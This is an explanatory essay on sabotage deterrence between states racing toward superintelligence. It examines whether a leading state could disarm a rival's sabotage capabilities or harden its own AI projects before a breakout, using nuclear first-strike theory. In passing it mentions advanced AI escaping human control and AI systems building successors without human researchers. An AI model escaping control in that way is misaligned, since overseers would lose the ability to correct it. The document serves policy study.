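# Disarming a rival's means of sabotage before an AI breakout

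## Sabotage as a deterrent, and two ways a leader could escape it

Superintelligence is AI, not yet built, that would far surpass people at nearly all mental work. Some strategists believe that the first state to control it alone could dominate every other state, and that the others would foresee this and try to sabotage the project. Sabotage deterrence is the hope that the threat of sabotage will keep any state from a dash, an all-out attempt to reach superintelligence before rivals can react. The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

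The leader is the state that could reach decisive AI capability sooner, and the slower state relies on sabotage to stop it. In much of the literature, the leader is the United States and the slower state is China. The slower state's threat depends on hackers with a way into the leader's networks, missiles, and the satellites and command links that direct those missiles. The leader might attack these before it races for decisive capability, or move its AI projects beyond their reach. Few writers on AI have set out these options in full, and much of the argument has to be reconstructed from the older debate about nuclear first strikes.

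### Why a rival's superintelligence would alarm a state

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, give the fullest defence of the premise. A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else. They mention missile defences, drones and destructive cyberweapons, but emphasise the general speed of invention more than any one device. Such a state might neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces. Promises of peaceful use would not reassure rivals much, since Russia, for example, would hardly stake its survival on an American assurance. The developer might also lose control of the system, which would threaten its allies as well as its enemies.

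The leading countries are only months apart, and a lead that short is not normally decisive. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that it could become decisive through what they call intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves and each generation designs the next. A state that started this process slightly earlier could pull far ahead before its rivals started.

The RAND researcher Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that events will unfold this way. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with years between a discovery and its use in the world. If he is right, there is no single finish line to race toward, and most of the problem goes away. But Mazarr grants that perceptions will matter at least as much as reality. A government that believed in a sudden leap could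 act on that belief even if it was wrong.

### The proposal and its ladder

*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the people who proposed MAIM, says that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would not stand by if an American monopoly on power were imminent. They would act to disable the AI project behind it, and a leader who expects this has less reason to start one.

The slower state could escalate in steps. It could begin with espionage, which damages nothing but shows how far the leader has got and may provide access to its systems. The next step is covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run (the long computation that produces a model) or its data. After that come overt cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities beyond AI. Part of the purpose of escalating one step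 at a time is to show growing alarm and a readiness to go further, while giving the leader a chance to stop.

Such sabotage has precedents. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, list the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of the German bomb project in the Second World War, and American cyber operations against North Korea's nuclear programme. They note that most historical sabotage took place during wars, and that destroying data centres would go far beyond anything in current relations between the United States and China. The lower rungs of escalation are therefore much more credible than the upper ones.

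Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are currently exposed to sabotage. The hardware costs billions of dollars and sits in large, hot buildings that are hard to put underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They propose adding agreed inspections and warnings about what would trigger sabotage. The main trigger they suggest is recursion, in which a large fleet of AIs builds its successors without human researchers.

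### Denial, punishment and the timing of an attack

A state can deter an act by denial or by punishment, the standard terms used in RAND's 2018 paper on cross-domain deterrence. Denial makes the act likely to fail, as a strong safe does with burglary. Punishment leaves the act possible but makes whoever commits it suffer for it, as a prison sentence does.

Nuclear deterrence works mainly by punishment. The victim of a nuclear attack cannot undo it, but can destroy the attacker in return if enough of its own force survives. Wohlstetter (1959), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, made that condition central to American strategy. MAIM works mainly by denial. Hendrycks and Khoja say explicitly that it does not depend on retaliation, because rivals disrupt a project when they see it as an imminent threat, without waiting for anyone to attack them. Sabotage works even if the leader doesn't know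 who did it, since the training run is ruined either way. Critics accept this description. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* draws the same contrast, and Mazarr goes further and calls MAIM an inversion of Cold War logic, because peace then rested on neither side being able to gain from striking first. MAIM's most escalated responses do include some punishment, since missile strikes and a wider war would hurt the leader well beyond the loss of its AI project.

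Denial alone can be a weak deterrent. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whose objection Hendrycks and Khoja report, observe that a state that halts its AI programme loses much the same thing as one whose programme is sabotaged. The leader may therefore have little to lose by trying. Suppose, roughly, that a dash costs a tenth of what success is worth, that restraint brings the leader nothing, and that failure loses it only the money spent. Sabotage would then have to succeed more than 90% of the time to make the attempt not worthwhile.

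The requirement is much lower if restraint is worth something in itself. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development, either of which may secretly resume. If one is caught in time, the other resumes too, and the cheater loses its head start in the open race that follows. Gan assigns illustrative values of 2.5 to mutual restraint, 3.2 to an unanswered breakout, and 1.0 to the race. With those values, a 32% chance of being caught in time makes cheating no better than complying. This threshold only removes the incentive to cheat, and a country that cheated anyway would still get away with it about 68% of the time.

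Denial also has to come before the act succeeds. A nuclear reprisal can still punish an attack hours later, but sabotage may achieve nothing once the leader has superintelligence. So the slower state has to strike early, and strategists distinguish two kinds of early attack. *Striking First* (2006), a RAND study for the US Air Force, defines a preemptive attack as a response to an attack that seems imminent, with the motive of striking first rather than second. The standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. A preventive attack responds to a danger that is still growing, and its motive is to fight sooner rather than later, usually because the balance of power is shifting against the attacker. The classic example is Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor in Iraq. The study treats the two as ends of a continuum.

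Hendrycks and Khoja call sabotage under MAIM preemption, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development. By RAND's definitions, much of it looks closer to prevention, since a state training a model is not necessarily about to attack anyone. International law accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defence but usually not a preventive one, and the political damage is greater when other countries do not consider the threat dire. RAND cites Israel's decision in October 1973 not to preempt Egypt, when such damage outweighed a considerable military advantage. A slower state with similar worries would hesitate, and may then act too late.

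An attack by the leader on the slower state's means of sabotage is an odder case. Like other anticipatory attacks, it would forestall a blow that the attacker expects. But states that launch preventive attacks usually fear that their position will weaken over time, whereas the leader's position is improving. The leader would be attacking to clear the way for its own AI breakout.

### Breakout time

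Breakout time is how long a state needs, from the decision to dash, to reach an AI capability that its rivals can no longer counter. Sabotage deterrence then has one basic timing condition:

*time to detect + time to decide + time to act < the leader's breakout time*

Barnett and Scher state nearly the same requirement, but they define breakout as the point when a state secretly exceeds the permitted level of capability, which might come well before its rivals become helpless. Failing to meet the requirement could be irreversible. Mazarr argues that a side that reaches superintelligence before being attacked could block the other's attack, and so could veto the other's whole strategy.

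According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most projections put breakout time, the step from recursion to superintelligence, at months to years, which would leave rivals plenty of time. They are replying to David Abecassis, who thinks it could take days to weeks. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also favours months to years. It adds that, within that range, progress that is too fast may catch China unawares, while progress that is too slow may never give the United States a decisive advantage, which leaves less to deter. An unexpected algorithmic breakthrough could invalidate the estimate.

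Construction time limits how quickly a leader can break out only if it still has to build data centres. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports, citing the research group Epoch AI, that the fastest completed build of a frontier data centre took about four months and that the fastest planned build at gigawatt scale is 12 months. A leader that already has its data centres can skip this stage, so its rivals would not get the warning that a large building site gives. Barnett and Scher add that breakout times may be very short, even with limited computing power, where AI systems can automate AI research.

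Breakout time can also shrink without anyone visibly doing anything. In Gan's model, where the roles differ from those in MAIM, the country that is behind cheats on the pause and the leader responds by resuming its own research. The leader keeps its lead only if it detects the cheating and responds before the cheater catches up. Catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year of honest compliance, and 5.7 months after two years. A ten-month delay in detection would therefore be short enough at the start but too long a year later. Catch-up time shrinks because each country's stock of computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a country that cheats later closes the same capability gap faster.

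The inputs are a scenario rather than a forecast, but the mechanism should also apply to sabotage. A slower state cannot assume that last year's preparations are still adequate. The winner in Gan's model also depends on which level of capability is the finish line. The cheating country can overtake the paused leader, but the leader can still reach the model's final level first after it resumes. Whether overtaking the leader counts as a breakout depends on what the cheating country could do with a temporary lead.

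### The leader's two escapes

According to Barnett and Scher, the stability of a sabotage regime depends on how well states can see each other's AI projects, how well they can sabotage them, and how long breakout takes. A leader that cannot shorten its breakout time can still try to reduce its rivals' ability to see and sabotage its projects.

Disarming first means degrading the slower state's means of sabotage before dashing. The targets would be its cyber units and the access they have gained, its missiles and aircraft, and the sensors and command links they all depend on. Nuclear strategists call such attacks counterforce because they aim at an opponent's weapons rather than its cities. The leader only has to reduce the surviving sabotage capacity until the slower state can no longer stop the project in the time available.

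Hardening protects the project through tighter security, burial, dispersal or active defence, and leaves the slower state's forces alone. A state can also harden its project without planning a breakout. Mazarr recommends dispersing, concealing and defending American AI facilities so that nobody can launch a successful first strike on them, and any leader has ordinary reasons to protect its models from theft. Barnett and Scher point out that sabotage deterrence needs security strong enough to stop non-state groups from stealing a model but weak enough to let a rival government see the project and sabotage it. That range is narrow, and a government that cares about its secrets may well make its security too tight for sabotage to work.

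*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if partial hardening made projects very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which it calls dangerously unstable. The slower state would lose its intermediate options and have to choose between doing nothing and launching missile strikes. Proponents of MAIM reply that serious hardening would take time, slow the leader's research and reveal its intentions.

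A hypothetical case shows how the two escapes work. Suppose the leader's breakout time is eight months. The slower state would need two months to notice a dash, one to decide what to do and two weeks to act. The leader holds back because the slower state could stop it with more than four months to spare. One night, the leader cuts off the slower state's hackers from its data centres, wipes the systems they work from, and disables the satellites and command links that the slower state's missile force relies on. Repairs will take a year. The leader begins its dash the next morning and expects to finish four months before the repairs are complete.

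Suppose instead that the leader attacks nobody. Over three years it moves its training runs to a dozen guarded sites, some under rock, and all cut off from outside networks and ringed with air defences. When it begins its dash, the slower state notices within two months and decides within three, as it had planned, but none of its sabotage attempts succeeds before the eight months are up.

In both versions, the slower state could at first deter the leader by threatening sabotage, but it had lost that ability by the time the leader attempted a breakout. Does the threat still deter if the leader can remove it?

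## What the nuclear first-strike debate established

In the 1950s, American strategists concluded that a threat of nuclear retaliation deters only if the forces behind it could survive an attack and still strike back, an ability they came to call second-strike capability. Much of the debate since then has been about how to tell whether a country has this capability, and what its rivals may do if it doesn't.

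### Forces that can strike second

Most Western commentators at the time assumed that two nuclear powers would deter each other automatically. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand missiles and the United States only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, Soviet aggression would be folly. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombs would probably never reach their targets. Even if the bombers stood at ten separate bases, in shelters that could withstand anything except being inside a bomb crater, each would have about a one in a million chance of surviving the attack.

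Counting weapons in peacetime can therefore badly overstate a deterrent. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It must be safe and affordable to run in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the enemy's defences, and destroy targets that may be sheltered. A bomber with an 80% chance of clearing each of the last five would complete its mission only about a third of the time. The attacker can also study the force for years and concentrate on its weakest point. For example, submarines are difficult to send orders to, even though they are hard to find.

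Spreading the weapons out helps only up to a point. A squadron of heavy bombers and its tankers might cost half a billion dollars over five years, and one missile costing about $16 million could destroy an unprotected squadron. After allowing for missiles that fail or miss, Wohlstetter put the cost ratio at ten to one or better in the attacker's favour.

Wohlstetter also thought that deterrence depends on what a government expects to happen if it does nothing. Soviet leaders who feared an American attack, or disastrous defeat in a smaller war, might decide that a surprise attack was the lesser risk. The danger would be greatest if each side could destroy the other's forces by firing first. He compared this to a gun duel in a Western, where whoever delays is likely to die.

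This meant that some weapons could provoke the attack they were supposed to deter. The United States was placing Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe, close to the Soviet Union and, according to press reports, without bomb-resistant shelters. The missiles could do great damage if used in a surprise attack but were unlikely to survive a Soviet one, so they might give the Soviet Union a reason to strike first. A slower state is in much the same position if its means of sabotage work only when nobody attacks them first.

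### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling examined how such a situation could lead to a war that neither side wanted. He first set out the problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a 1958 RAND paper that became a chapter of his 1960 book, *The Strategy of Conflict*. In the book, he imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may fear that the other is about to shoot, or that the other fears being shot, so each has a reason to fire first.

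Schelling uses a simple game to test whether rational people could end up shooting for this reason. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0 to each. Neither side would attack if it trusted the other. He then adds some probability, P, that the opponent will attack anyway, out of irrationality, by accident, or because it values victory more than anyone thought.

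If P is 20%, waiting is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, while attacking is worth only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If P is 80%, waiting is worth −0.2 and attacking is worth 0.1, so attacking is better. More generally, if a successful surprise attack is worth h, waiting is better as long as

*P < 1 − h*

With Schelling's numbers, the limit is 50%.

In this model, mutual fear does not gradually turn a small risk of attack into a large one. If both sides are below the limit and both know it, neither has to worry about the other's fears, but if either side is above it, war is certain. For example, if one side has an 80% chance of attacking irrationally and the second has a 20% chance, the second has to attack in self-defence, and the first, foreseeing this, attacks as well.

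When Schelling adds imperfect warning systems, a gradual spiral appears. A government that fears attack more will accept weaker evidence that one is under way. This makes it less likely to be caught by surprise but more likely to launch on a false alarm. The opponent now has more to fear and adjusts its own system in the same way. If, for illustration, each side raised its probability of attacking by half of any increase in the other's, an initial rise of one percentage point would grow to about 1.3 points and stop. If each side responded by more than the full increase, the rise would not stop. Both sides would be safer if they agreed to make their systems less sensitive, but neither could easily check how much evidence the other would require in a crisis.

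All of this assumes that both sides prefer peace to victory. If victory is worth more than peace, so that h exceeds 1, a side that is sure of achieving surprise should attack however much it trusts its opponent. Peace can still hold if surprise is uncertain. If surprise succeeds only with probability Q, the limit on P becomes 1 − Qh. With h at 1.2 and surprise working half the time, peace holds as long as P is below 40%. Schelling concluded that a country can gain by visibly limiting its own capacity for surprise, or even by paying to improve its opponent's warning system.

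The case where h exceeds 1 is most relevant to AI. A leader that expects a successful dash to bring permanent superiority may well value that above continued peace, and then mutual reassurance will not restrain it. It will hold back only if it doubts that disarming the slower state would work.

Schelling also showed that cutting arsenals can make a first strike easier. Suppose a country needs ten missiles to survive an attack in order to retaliate adequately, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the country has 20 missiles, an attacker needs only 20 to leave it with ten. If it has 200, the attacker needs more than 800, or over four per target. Schelling pointed out that concern about surprise attack could therefore favor an arms agreement that allows more missiles, the reverse of the usual answer.

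### Measuring the temptation to strike first

*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) defines first-strike stability as a condition in which neither superpower believes that a crisis would give the other a reason to attack first. Glenn Kent, a retired US Air Force general, and David Thaler turned the idea into an index in 1989. Kent explains how the index works in his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (RAND, 2008).

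The first step is to calculate what a nuclear war would cost each side:

*cost = damage suffered + 0.3 × (1 − damage inflicted)*

Damage is the share of what a country values that is destroyed. What it values includes its population, war industry and leadership. Kent included the second term because he assumed that each side would want to hurt the other but would care more about protecting itself. He chose the weight of 0.3, and users of the method can change it.

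Each side has one cost if it strikes first and another if it strikes second. The index multiplies the two sides' ratios:

*index = (US cost of striking first ÷ US cost of striking second) × (Soviet cost of striking first ÷ Soviet cost of striking second)*

A value of 1 means that neither side gains anything by striking first, while 0 means that at least one side could avoid all losses by doing so. The table shows two invented cases in which the two sides have identical forces. Most weapons would survive an attack in the first case, but few would in the second.

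| | Well-protected forces | Exposed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the side that strikes first | 85% | 10% |
| Damage to the side that strikes second | 90% | 80% |
| Cost of striking first | 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.88 | 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.16 |
| Cost of striking second | 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.945 | 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 1.07 |
| Index | (0.88 ÷ 0.945)² ≈ 0.87 | (0.16 ÷ 1.07)² ≈ 0.02 |

In the first case, war is a catastrophe for both sides, whoever starts it. In the second, a government that thought war likely would have an overwhelming reason to start it.

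*Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces* (Canavan, 1997) applies a similar measure to a more detailed model of the two forces. Each side has 1,000 vulnerable missiles and 1,000 other valuable targets, and each warhead has a 60% chance of destroying the missile it is aimed at. Because the sides are identical, Canavan uses a single ratio instead of multiplying two. The ratio is close to 1 if each missile has one warhead and about 0.6 if each has three.

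The difference comes from how much an attacker can destroy with one missile. A missile with a single warhead destroys 0.6 enemy missiles on average, so the attacker uses up more missiles than it destroys. A missile with three warheads can attack three silos, destroying an average of 1.8 missiles carrying 5.4 warheads. Putting many weapons in one place makes them an attractive target, and a slower state's cyber operations would be one too if it ran most of them from a few sites.

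Kent found that the real American and Soviet forces of the 1980s were fairly stable, since both had many weapons that the other could not destroy. Some of the policy conclusions were unpopular. Sending submarines to sea and putting bombers on alert in a crisis looks threatening, but makes a first strike less rewarding. An arms treaty that cut the number of submarines could reduce stability unless each side kept a larger share of its remaining submarines at sea. Even some cheating could be stabilising, because neither side can destroy missiles it cannot locate.

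The index leaves out panic, bad information and misread intentions, and Kent did not claim that it captures everything that could start a war. Under its cost formula, war can also never come out better than peace, because the lowest possible cost is zero. That assumption is reasonable for an all-out nuclear exchange, but much less so for an attack on cyber units and satellites by a state that hopes to gain lasting dominance.

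### Protecting weapons and protecting cities

The same reasoning implied that a country should protect its weapons and leave its cities exposed, which many people found perverse. If one side hardens its missile silos, the other gains less by attacking them, and the first side can wait more safely in a crisis. Defending cities weakens the other side's retaliation. A missile defence that could not stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles the other side had left after a first strike, so building one can look to the other side like preparation for such a strike.

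Kent's memoir gives an example with notional forces. The United States has 5,000 missile warheads and the Soviet Union 7,000, and each can intercept 3,800 incoming warheads. If the Soviet Union strikes first with 5,000 warheads, 1,200 get through and destroy much of the American land-based force. The United States is left with 3,800 warheads, and Soviet defences can stop all of them. If the United States strikes first, Soviet defences stop all 1,500 of its warheads capable of destroying silos, and 3,200 Soviet warheads then get through American defences in retaliation. With these defences, the Soviet Union can escape missile damage only if it attacks first, a situation Kent called conditional survival.

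Kent and Thaler concluded in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (1990) that nationwide missile defences would generally erode stability if the superpowers built them in competition. Stability was lowest at intermediate levels of defence, where each side could greatly reduce the damage to itself by striking first. When Kent showed a chart of this to a senior official in the American missile defence programme, the official pointed near the middle and said, "This is where we want to be," although stability was lowest there.

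The index also rises again if only one side has very strong defences. That side is safe whether it strikes first or second, and its opponent suffers terribly either way, so neither gains much by going first. Stability in this sense means only that there is little temptation to strike first. One country can still be entirely at another's mercy, so a state that is behind in AI would take little comfort from such stability.

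The argument against city defences had already influenced policy. In the early 1960s Kent led a Pentagon study of ways to limit damage from a Soviet attack, including missile defences and fallout shelters. He found that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such measures with a larger attack, and that enlarging the attack would cost less than the measures did. American policy shifted toward securing the ability to retaliate.

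In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which banned nationwide missile defences. It allowed each country to defend two sites, its capital and a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site per country. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow, while the United States chose a missile field in North Dakota. Cost as well as theory motivated the treaty, since nationwide defences would have been extremely expensive.

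The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, and the principle behind it remains contested. In *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, a Heritage Foundation paper, Peters (2026) argues for abandoning mutual vulnerability because any two of three comparable nuclear powers could combine to gain first-strike superiority over the third. The distinction is also hard to apply to AI because it is unclear whether a data centre should count as a weapon or a city.

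### Can a disarming strike succeed?

By the end of the Cold War, most scholars thought that the major powers had secure second-strike forces and would keep them. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press challenged this in *The End of MAD?* (2006; MAD is mutual assured destruction). In their model, an American surprise attack on Russia's long-range nuclear forces had a good chance of destroying every missile silo, submarine and bomber base. In an accompanying article, they reported that the result held if American weapons were 20% less accurate than assumed, or only 70% reliable, or if Russian silos were 50% harder.

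The result depends heavily on the scenario, in which Russian forces are on peacetime alert, with few if any submarines at sea and mobile missiles mostly in their garrisons, and Russia does not launch its missiles before the American warheads arrive. Lieber and Press did not say that such an attack was likely, or that it would certainly work in practice.

*The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) argued that technology was making nuclear forces everywhere more vulnerable. It estimated that an American land-based missile had about a 54% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and a 74% chance in 2017. For submarine-launched missiles, the chance rose from 9% to 80%. If an attacker fires two warheads at each of 200 silos, and the warheads fail independently, about 42 silos survive when each warhead has a 54% chance of success, but only eight survive when each has an 80% chance.

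Accuracy does not help against weapons that an attacker cannot find, and countries with good reason to fear a first strike have relied increasingly on mobile missiles and submarines. Lieber and Press think that better sensors are eroding this protection too. They examined how well radar satellites and drones could watch the roads that North Korea's mobile missiles would have to use, and concluded that hiding was becoming much harder. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, doubt that advanced AI would eliminate the remaining protection, partly because nuclear weapons are not networked and seawater limits how far useful traces of a submarine can travel.

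Critics of counterforce usually concede that a first strike might destroy most of an enemy's weapons, but they deny that this is enough. McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1969 that political leaders would regard a decision that brought even one hydrogen bomb down on one of their own cities as a catastrophic blunder. If he was right, an attacker would have to be nearly certain of destroying every weapon, and a model that shows a good chance of complete success does not provide that certainty.

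Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter made the fullest case against the policy in *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (2016). They doubt that the United States could keep a significant ability to limit the damage from Chinese retaliation, because China could respond with more missiles, more mobile launchers and better ways of getting past defences. They also think the ability would add little to deterrence, create pressure to attack early in a crisis before Chinese missiles dispersed, and convince China that American intentions were hostile.

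Lieber and Press make the stronger technical argument about fixed targets. The evidence on mobile targets is more mixed, since the defender can change its behaviour once it knows what the sensors can see. Bundy's point is the strongest reason to think that nuclear deterrence survives anyway, but it applies poorly to sabotage. While a single surviving warhead can destroy a city, a surviving team of hackers may only delay a training run by a few weeks, so a leader could accept a much less complete disarming strike than a nuclear attacker could.

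### The attack on China that did not happen

The counterforce dispute concerns existing weapons, but in 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking a nuclear programme before it had produced a weapon. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the episode from declassified records in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000).

Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be extremely dangerous. In July 1963, while Averell Harriman was in Moscow to negotiate a ban on most nuclear tests, Kennedy told him to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. Meanwhile, American military planners looked at air strikes, sabotage and a blockade.

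Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, examined the case for attacking China's nuclear facilities in detail in April 1964. His options included conventional American bombing, an air attack by Taiwan, sabotage by agents already in China, and a sabotage team dropped by parachute. He was sceptical of all of them because the United States could not be sure that it had found all the important facilities, and China would probably rebuild whatever it lost. An attack might therefore delay the Chinese programme by only a few years, and it could bring Chinese retaliation and severe diplomatic damage. Johnson did not think the delay was worth these risks, because a small Chinese arsenal would do little to change a military balance that overwhelmingly favoured the United States.

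President Johnson's senior advisers reached a similar conclusion on September 15, 1964. They decided they would rather let China carry out a nuclear test than launch an unprovoked attack. They left open the possibility of striking the nuclear sites if the United States and China were already fighting for some other reason, and agreed to approach the Soviet Union again. Bundy raised the matter with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later that month, but Dobrynin treated a Chinese bomb as more or less inevitable.

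The episode is good evidence that even overwhelming superiority is not enough to make a government attack. It is weaker evidence about what the leader in an AI race would do on the verge of superintelligence, because the Americans expected to stay far ahead of China whether or not they attacked, and stopping the Chinese programme would not have led to anything more valuable.

China tested its first bomb on October 16, 1964. American intelligence analysts had expected it to use plutonium and had concentrated on a suspected reactor at Baotou. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which the analysts did not think was producing yet.

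## The view that the leader can remove the threat, so it does not deter

A leader on the verge of superintelligence could see much more to gain from an attack than American officials did in 1964. If the slower state's hackers and missiles were the only obstacles to lasting dominance, the leader would have a strong reason to disable them first.

In its strongest form, the argument runs as follows:

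1. Reaching superintelligence first would be worth an enormous amount to the leader.
2. Sabotage is the main thing that could stop it.
3. The leader can degrade the slower state's means of sabotage, or keep them away from its projects.
4. Breakout time is short, so the leader has to hold off sabotage only briefly.
5. The threat of sabotage therefore gives the leader a reason to attack the forces behind it, and does not deter a dash.

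The full argument is a reconstruction. Each premise has supporters, but they are mostly different people, and several of them would reject the conclusion.

### What the leader stands to gain

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who proposed MAIM, agree that the prize is enormous. They compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors who faced the Aztecs. In the RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) describe similar expectations about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. They argue that an all-out race would be dangerous because each state would expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

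The political scientist James Fearon thinks AGI is a much smaller prize. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he argues that AGI would not let a state safely invade a rival with well-prepared nuclear forces, and would give it only limited power to coerce such a rival. If he is right, the leader has less reason to take risks. But the leader will act on what it believes, and Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist with a chapter in the same collection, thinks decision-makers' expectations about AGI matter more for deterrence than how close it really is.

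### Whether sabotage is what holds the leader back

A leader might also hold back for fear of losing control of the system it builds. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this fear would not restrain anyone once a race was under way. In his model, the winner takes nearly everything, while a catastrophe harms both sides equally, whoever causes it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that whoever deploys superintelligence has an 80% chance of winning a prize worth 10 and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that inflicts a loss of 100 on each side. Deploying is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. Waiting while the rival deploys is worth −20, because the side that waits faces the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of the prize. If the loss from the catastrophe is 1,000, the two values become −192 and −200, so deploying is still better by 8. Making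 the shared catastrophe worse therefore does not make waiting more attractive. Waiting would be better if the side that deployed also faced an expected loss of more than 8 that fell on it alone.

Tan suggests imposing such a loss through liability. Sabotage would have a similar effect, since it damages the project that is racing ahead but not the other side's. In a race like the one Tan describes, sabotage could be one of the few things that would make a leader stop.

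The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the leader does not. A leader with a comfortable head start could wait for a while before the rival was able to deploy. Tan also reports a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which the two sides choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe is larger than the advantage of going first.

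Even if the threat remains, sabotage may not be much of an obstacle. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that it would probably delay a project without stopping it. Developers who discover tampering with a training run can return to an earlier copy of the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the essay's wargames, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. The essay concedes that a few wargames are thin evidence.

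China might not even want to sabotage an American project. Mueller suggests that China could let the United States reach AGI first, steal the results and try to put them to better use.

These doubts weaken the case for sabotage deterrence, but they also weaken the case for disarming first. A leader that expects sabotage to delay it by only a few weeks can go ahead anyway. Attacking the rival's means of sabotage makes sense only if they would otherwise have a good chance of stopping the dash and are fragile enough to remove.

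### Taking away the means of sabotage

In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND published a paper on the national security problems that AGI might create, and Mitre presented its argument to a US Senate subcommittee the next month. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) began with the possibility of a "wonder weapon". His example was an AI capability so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's cyber defences that it allowed a "splendid first cyber strike", which would completely disable the enemy's ability to strike back in cyberspace. The phrase echoes "splendid first strike", a term for a nuclear attack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate.

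Many of the forces such a strike would disable are the ones a slower state needs for cyber sabotage. But Mitre presents the weapon only as a possibility, and it might not stop missiles or agents on the ground.

Fearon considers a broader version in which one side's AGI finds every hidden foothold and software flaw that the enemy's hackers rely on, and also disables the enemy's command, communications and surveillance systems. He thinks this could greatly strengthen conventional military operations, "at least in the short run", but he doesn't know whether it is realistic or whether the attacker could keep it secret beforehand. A short-lived advantage might be enough to complete a dash, even if it isn't enough to conquer and hold territory.

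The leader could also block sabotage by hardening its own projects. Barnett and Scher suggest that states could keep deterrence stable by strengthening their ability to observe and sabotage each other's projects, but a leader planning a breakout would want its own to be harder to observe and sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* raises the possibility that AI-assisted monitoring will make covert sabotage increasingly difficult, so part of this may happen anyway.

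Some methods of sabotage offer few targets for a disarming attack. IAPS lists assassinating leading researchers and covertly hiring American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or blow up data centres. The leader could not prevent these by bombing a base or wiping a computer network, although better guards and police work would help.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, IAPS researchers Wildeford and Delaney also say the most important question is whether enough of the rival's means of sabotage would survive. They identify seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective, and find four missing from MAIM and the other three uncertain.

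| Feature of nuclear deterrence | Does it hold for MAIM? |
|---|---|
| A nuclear launch is a clear red line | No. AI advances gradually, so it is unclear which step should trigger a response |
| The victim can see an attack coming | No. A state may hide its projects, and outsiders may misjudge what its AI can do |
| The victim knows who attacked | No. AI could imitate another country's methods |
| The ability to retaliate very probably survives a first strike | Uncertain. Nobody knows what future AI attacks will look like, or whether defences will stop them |
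| Retaliation very probably succeeds | Uncertain. A state can rebuild data centres or move its training runs elsewhere |
| States rarely lose control of their weapons | Uncertain. Advanced AI might escape human control |
| Both sides understand all this | No. Few governments think in these terms yet |

The comparison is somewhat awkward because MAIM works mainly by denial. But the survival of a rival's means of sabotage matters just as much for denial as for punishment, because hackers who have lost their access cannot sabotage anything.

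Wildeford and Delaney express only a doubt on this point and do not claim that a leader could destroy its rival's means of sabotage. They also think states could probably protect their nuclear forces well enough to retain a credible second strike. Together, these judgements suggest that a slower state might lose much of its ability to sabotage AI projects but remain a dangerous nuclear power.

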